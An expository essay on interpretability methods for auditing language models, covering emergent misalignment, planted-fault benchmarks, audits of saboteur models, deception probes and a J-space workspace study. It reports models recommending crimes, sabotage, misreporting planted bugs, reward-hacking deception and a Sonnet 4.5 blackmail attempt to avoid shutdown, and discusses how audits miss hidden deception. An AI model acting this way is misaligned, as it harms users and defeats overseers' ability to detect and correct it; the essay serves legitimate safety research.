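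This is one of the few comparisons that includes circuit tracing, and the result is disappointing for mechanistic research. Zhong and colleagues think most tools failed because they mainly showed which facts the model had read, whereas the gradients showed which facts decided the answer. Attribution graphs should also show which facts decided the answer, but these graphs relied on dictionaries from Gemma Scope. DeepMind released those dictionaries long before anyone planted these rules, so they may have had no features for the rules.

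### Do planted problems resemble real ones?

How researchers plant a behaviour affects which tools can find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many of the models in *Pando* had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent find its rule. In another set of 19 test models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

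These are correlations, and the clearest involve a single tool. But they suggest that some interpretability methods have looked worse than they are because the test models were damaged.

Other test models are too easy to diagnose, because narrow training leaves readable traces in a model, as Julian Minder and his colleagues found. Researchers can subtract the original model's activations on ordinary web text from the retrained model's, translate the difference into words, and often see what the training was about. The method needs neither a dictionary of features nor a concept chosen in advance, so top-down researchers can find unexpected changes too. It might work less well on a fault that emerged gradually from months of varied training.

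It is therefore hard to say how far these benchmarks overstate or understate what interpretability can do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best case for discovering problems through learned features comes from one that surprised researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money,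 it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Nothing about car maintenance explains why a model would recommend robbing a bank. To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They recorded the average activity of each of the 2.1 million features in a sparse autoencoder.
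2. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become and kept 1,000.
3. They steered with each of the 1,000, and kept the ten that changed the amount of misalignment most while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They looked at which texts activated these ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

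This suggests an explanation. GPT-4o probably learned many characters from the text it was first trained on, including some that give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters because they make that advice more likely, and the model picks up their other habits too.

A top-down researcher could easily have made a direction for a toxic character, but would first have had to think of it. Few people would have put sarcasm on a list of possible causes. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say the autoencoder let them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering did. But the idea of a toxic character also came from the reasoning model o3-mini, which, when trained to give bad answers, sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it had a "bad boy" persona. They also didn't need the feature to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Training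 the model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

The toxic persona feature was most impressive as an early warning. The researchers varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the tests showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

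By then the researchers knew which feature to watch. They had found it using prompts chosen to bring out a known problem, and they had a reliable way to grade the answers. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But without a test for the behaviour, someone would have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

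*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) shows how human expectations re-enter when researchers choose which features to examine. It ranks features by how much their activity changed and takes the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases for each type of training data. It then selects from these by hand, giving priority to features linked to jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or a mocking tone. This is sensible when researchers know what they are looking for, but a dangerous feature with an unremarkable description could easily be overlooked.

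### What developers' audits have caught

Both approaches have found surprises in audits of commercial models. Anthropic learned more about how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests by checking which features had grown during training. Talking to a model can also reveal things nobody would have listed in advance. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used an agent to hold hundreds of parallel conversations with it. Among other behaviours, this showed that two copies of Opus 4 very often began to express spiritual bliss when left to talk to each other for long enough.

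*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's audits work. A person working with an automated agent audited five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The pair identified all three and didn't flag either of the harmless models.

This is reassuring about open sabotage, but the saboteurs were not trained to hide it. Five models is also a small sample. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

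Concealment makes a clean result much less informative. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, the agent found the hidden behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the tools. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit would find one 22.2% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

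(0.5 × 0.778) / (0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5) = 44%

With a detection rate of 58%, it would fall to 30%. An auditor who finds a problem can often confirm it by testing the model's behaviour, as the agent did with the bottled water. But interpreting a search that finds nothing requires knowing how often the tools miss problems, and nobody knows that rate for problems that are natural and well hidden.

### Could a complete list of features rule out lying?

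Olah hopes mechanistic interpretability will eventually support claims such as "a model will never lie". No amount of ordinary testing can support such a claim, because tests measure a model's average performance on a certain kind of input, while the claim covers every input, including ones unlike anything in the tests. Olah would settle for ruling out deliberate failures, though he says it is unclear how to define them.

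Nobody can check every possible input or state of a network. Even 100 features that are either on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, but a list of the features themselves would have only 100 entries. With a complete list, researchers could find every feature that might play a part in lying and study what activates it and what it does. Olah thinks this might cover all of a model's behaviour in some sense, if researchers can solve superposition and make their methods work on very large models. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

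Existing dictionaries are far from complete. The features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in its activations unexplained. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, otherwise fairly optimistic about the field, guessed that ruling out a deceptive feature would take an explanation something like 99.9% complete. The unexplained part matters more here than in most research because even one dangerous feature in it would be a problem.

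A deeper objection is that a list of features may never be complete in the sense Olah needs, because a system can have knowledge or behavior that no particular part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because a search hundreds of moves deep gave that move the best expected result, yet no single part of the program represents that reason. Many animals likewise behave as though they were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, but this behavior is the combined effect of many separate habits, and nothing inside the animals represents the goal.

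Deception could work the same way. Suppose a sales assistant has learned to mention good reviews when a customer hesitates, to keep its answers short when asked about reliability, and to change the subject after a complaint. Each habit might have its own feature with a harmless description. Together the habits mislead customers about a faulty product, but someone going through the list of features would find none for deception.

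Despite this objection, features are still useful, because researchers have found that networks explicitly represent many important things, and a dictionary can reveal those. Dangerous deception may be among them, since a model that plans a lie over many steps might well need to represent what it is hiding and from whom. But enumerating features can only guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour if every such behaviour depends on a feature that people would recognise as dangerous, and nobody has shown that.

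Researchers could check how features interact as well as what each one means. In the example, a circuit might show that all three habits become active when the truth would lose a sale. This is a better plan, but it loses much of the appeal of enumeration because there are far more combinations to check than individual features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and real models have millions of features.

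Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide such guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that to be confident a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the rest was too small to contain the deception. He also doubts that any other method could provide a guarantee, and compares the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

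### Why an honesty direction gives no guarantee either

Top-down methods avoid having to list every feature by looking for one concept at a time. This makes them practical, but a low deception score rules out only what the probe's direction measures. If deception has no single direction, either because the model doesn't represent it explicitly or because it represents different kinds of lie differently, the probe may have nothing to detect. Even the deception probes that did well on realistic tests were trained on examples that people had thought of.

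More testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a probe catches all 10,000 lies in a test set. A probe with a true miss rate of 3 in 10,000 would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a miss rate of that size even for lies of the same kind. It gives no bound for kinds of lie that weren't in the test set.

Steering has the same limitation. Developers can steer a model towards honesty and check that it lies less often in their tests, but those tests can't show that it never lies. In *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty produced false confessions, so what a steered model says about itself isn't reliable evidence of its faults.

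Nanda proposes combining several imperfect safeguards instead. If three methods each miss 20% of dangerous cases, only 0.8% get past all three when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same cases. A learned dictionary may therefore be worth using alongside probes and behavioural tests even if it is worse on average, as long as it makes different mistakes. But a clever model that hides its intentions might cause all the methods to fail together, so developers can't treat the product of the miss rates as a guarantee.

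### Looking for faults that nobody planted

The most useful new evidence would come from faults that arose by accident. OpenAI has at least one candidate, a version of GPT-4o without safety training that it used for internal tests. While studying emergent misalignment, its researchers discovered that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Other developers have presumably found unexpected faults too. Developers could keep copies of such models and give them to auditors who haven't heard about the faults, along with some models in which no serious fault has been found.

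An experiment could compare three groups of auditors with equal time and computing power. The first would only talk to the models, the second could also use probes, steering and differences in activations, and the third could also use learned features and attribution graphs. The organisers would count both false alarms and real discoveries. If the third group regularly found faults that the others missed, that would show that an unsupervised dictionary gives auditors an advantage. If auditors found just as many faults through more conversation, as they usually did in *AuditBench*, developers would have little reason to use a dictionary for this purpose.

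A claim to have ruled out faults needs a more adversarial test. One team would build models that deceive people in particular situations, including some whose deception comes from many small habits, and mix them with honest models. A second team, with full access to the weights, would have to certify which models never deceive and say what its list of features leaves out. Certifying a deceptive model would show that the list can't be trusted, however complete it seemed. If the second team rejected every deceptive model and still certified most of the honest ones, even after the builders had studied its methods and built new models to evade them, enumerating features would deserve much more confidence than it does now.

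## How findings at the two levels can be connected

In the sales assistant example, several harmless-looking habits together amount to deception. A researcher who has found the habits needs to show that they add up to deception, and one who has found a deception direction needs to show what produces it. Causal abstraction helps with both. It is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, and it includes a way to test this experimentally.

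### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

S is a high-level variable, a quantity in the algorithm. The researcher proposes that the network stores S at some location L, such as a group of neurons, and then performs an interchange intervention. This is activation patching with a prediction from the algorithm:

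1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where it outputs 15, and save the activation at L.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at L with the saved one.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the network should output 12.

Other hypotheses about L predict different outputs:

| What the network uses from L | Output after the swap |
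|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

A probe might also be able to read z from L, but an output of 12 shows that the network doesn't use that information there.

A single swap could give the right answer by luck. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

network(a, with L from a′) = algorithm(a, with S from a′)

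and the same is true for the location that stores z. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs. Real networks rarely pass on all of them, so researchers report the share of swaps with the predicted result, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT got 88% right, and its activations partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older kind of network got only 46% right and showed no such match.

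The high-level variable can also be a concept like honesty. The test with models that believe the French capital is Paris or Lyon is an interchange intervention on a simple algorithm, in which the model says what it believes if it is honest and something else if it is not. Top-down researchers can supply the variable, and mechanistic researchers can look for where the network computes it.

### When the translation does the work

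Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, therefore lets researchers convert the activations to new coordinates, swap the values of some of them, and convert back. If the conversion is linear, a coordinate can be a direction like the ones top-down researchers use.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that each output has at least one activation that can produce it.

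To see why, imagine a network that gives each of the 1,000 possible inputs an arbitrary code number and looks up x + y + z in a table, without adding anything. A researcher claims that it computes x + y first, and translates each code into the values of x + y and z. For the input (1, 2, 3), both values are 3. If the researcher changes x + y to 9 and translates back, the result is the code for an input such as (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12, as predicted. The network seems to have passed the test, but the researcher's translation did the addition. With a different translation, the same test would appear to show that the network computes y + z first.

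Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They tested language models with random weights on the task with Mary and John, which such models can't do. With a flexible enough translation, the interchange interventions gave the predicted result 100% of the time. They also found a match in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either.

Researchers can respond by restricting the translation to a linear map. A linear map could not have turned arbitrary code numbers into sums, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their problem does not arise for linear maps. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, allows only a rotation and swaps only a few of the resulting dimensions. But this restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly. If they don't, a linear translation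 can miss a variable that the network uses, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Even when the translation between the two levels is linear, several algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose a layer only stores (x, y, z) and the network adds all three later. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) carries x + y. Replacing its value with the one from an input where x + y = 9 turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), so the output is 12, as it would be if the layer had computed x + y. But the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) passes the corresponding test for y + z, even though the network has done neither addition yet. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) handles this by comparing five hypotheses at each layer of a GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers: it has added none of them, one of the three possible pairs,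 or all three.

A network with random weights is a useful control here, much as random labels are for probes. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a model trains. A match is therefore more informative if a simple translation produces it in the trained model but not in the same model with random weights.

### From single words to a workspace

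Researchers need a hypothesis before they can use causal abstraction to test it. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took theirs from neuroscience in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a small part of their results enters a shared workspace that the others can read. Under this theory, people can report information and reason with it only if it is in the workspace.

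The researchers looked for something similar in Claude with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the model's final activations, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by this average table, J, and then by the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores, W, gives

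scores = W · normalise(J · activation)

The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Averaging matters because an activation can change how likely a word is in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Each word has its own direction, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

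Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers swapped the activations' readings on the "spider" and "ant" directions. An activation that read 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant" would now read 0 and 3, with everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

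A shared workspace should also let different processes read the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It failed most often when the original word was weak in the lens before the swap.

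Other processes do not depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected simple classification.

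Olah hoped that researchers would find something like organs above the level of circuits, and the J-space is a candidate. It works like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers constructed the J-space without grouping features learned by sparse autoencoders, and only a small fraction of those features belong to it. The features outside it are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. The next MLP layer amplifies J-space directions up to ten times as much as random ones, and it amplifies learned features more the closer they are to the J-space.

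The best evidence that this structure is more than a convenient grouping comes from testing a prediction about training. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say in one situation should change how it reasons in another. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for reflection, in cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model's dishonesty score when it reported on this work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. On a second test of deception, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing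 such directions raised it only to 0.23, so part of that improvement came from something else.

### How far the workspace account goes

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not the single idea of a prompt injection. It also gives an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they can't say whether the first third of the network contains no such content or the lens fails to read it. They also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, which makes the theory harder to refute.

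The comparison with the brain is loose too. A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company says it invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two say they questioned one of the researchers over several rounds and that the study changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the larger claims need independent tests on models from other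 developers.

### What part of a concept vector does the work

Researchers can also use the same tools in the other direction, to break a concept into its parts. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors much as top-down researchers do. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part made of 16 J-space directions and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

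To find out which part of the vector affects the model's answer, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. At every token, they tried to swap its choice for another using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaling both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time, and this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the relevant J-space readings at their original values.

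They found a similar division in probes for unstated intermediate steps, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country:

| Part of the probe direction swapped | New answer comes first |
|---|---|
| J-space part (about 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space readings held fixed | 6% |

So most of a concept vector can be irrelevant to the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The irrelevant part may still help a probe detect the concept, which is another reason why vectors that detect a concept well can be poor at steering the model.

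The researchers also broke down a concept with more obvious consequences, the model's recognition that it is being tested. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other responses, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

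Researchers can then look for the components that handle these directions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated from the weights which attention heads pass on J-space directions strongly and without mixing them up, and selected the top 1% in the workspace layers. To test these heads, they planted a concept in the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model normally named the concept in 54% of cases, but in only 9% without these heads. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. Removing the selected heads had little effect on the model's predictions in general, changing its top prediction for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

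This identifies components that relay and amplify the content but not those that produce it. Nobody has traced how "spins webs" becomes "spider" in this model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Researchers could look for the cause by building an attribution graph that ends at the "spider" direction instead of at an output token. The same approach could show which earlier features increase activation along a persona vector, and therefore whether the trait has one cause or several.

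### Checking descriptions in plain language

Several newer methods translate activations into sentences, which can express things a list of words can't, for example that a model is considering blackmail to avoid a shutdown. One method inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the model trying to hide?". A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation and then has to reconstruct the activation from it.

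Oracles can be useful for finding leads, as they were with the model that criticised AI regulation. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods take much more compute than the lens and may produce false explanations. Language models are good at writing plausible explanations, and an activation contains enough information about the surrounding text for an oracle to guess from. If the text is about an executive's affair and a planned shutdown, an oracle could mention blackmail even if blackmail played no part in the model's computation.

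A first check is to show only the text to another language model and ask it the same question. If it gives the same answer, the oracle's answer is weak evidence about what happened inside. The next is to treat the answer as a hypothesis about a high-level variable and intervene. Suppose an oracle says that the model is thinking of a spider. A researcher could swap "spider" for "ant" and question both the oracle and the model again:

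| Oracle says | Model answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6 | The oracle describes a concept the model uses |
| Ant | 8 | The oracle reads the direction, but the model relies on something else |
| Spider | 6 | The oracle reads traces that the model does not use here, or guesses from the context |

In the last case, the oracle's output could still be correct, because the swap leaves most of the spider representation in place. The output could describe information that is still present but no longer affects the answer.

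Longer descriptions need several such tests. To check the claim about blackmail, a researcher would have to change the representation of the shutdown and see whether the representation of blackmail weakens, then change the representation of blackmail and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These tests are needed even when an autoencoder reconstructs the activation well, because a good reconstruction shows that the text contains the right information but not that the model uses it as the text describes.

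### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even plentiful data about a system's small parts may not reveal its larger structure. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every one of its 3,510 transistors perfectly, which no one can do with the neurons of a brain. They could also check their results against the chip's known structure, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form parts such as adders and registers, and these parts carry out the instructions of a program.

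The methods found many patterns but didn't reveal the hierarchy that an engineer would use to explain the chip. Removing some transistors stopped one game from starting but not the others. These transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although they don't represent brightness in any useful sense. Methods that look for the main patterns in the activity of all the transistors did pick up real signals, such as the chip's clock.

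This warning applies to both approaches, because removing one transistor at a time resembles ablation, and looking for the main patterns in the activity resembles the way top-down researchers find directions. Researchers can make these mistakes even with complete access to a network's activations.

The hierarchy may still be possible to find despite this result, because Jonas and Kording used only three games as inputs and didn't design experiments to test a particular hypothesis. If someone had suspected that a group of transistors was an adder, they could have replaced its inputs with those from another run and checked whether it produced the sum they predicted. Engineers understand the chip because they know which intermediate parts to look for, but researchers studying a trained network have no list of such parts.

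Better-designed interventions have shown how parts of real brains are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one half, it could have seemed unimportant, much as GPT-2's name movers seemed unimportant when removed, until researchers found their backups.

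### Which level to start from

Researchers should start from the top when they can name the concept and want to know when it is present, how often it occurs or whether changing it affects behaviour. They don't need a circuit to find out whether a model recognises more tests than its predecessor did. Findings at the higher level are also more likely to carry over to other models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit follows can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, autoencoders from different training runs may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace.

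Researchers should start at lower levels when several explanations predict the same behaviour, or when an intervention works on some inputs and backfires on others. They should also start there when studying processes that a model does not put into words. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a text whose lines were all about the same length. Claude broke its lines in the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and Claude answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

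Someone who relied on the lens alone could have concluded that the model doesn't track line length unless asked. To explain the line breaks, researchers have to trace the components that produce them. A harmful habit that a model has practised often enough might work the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason not to monitor a model through the J-space alone.
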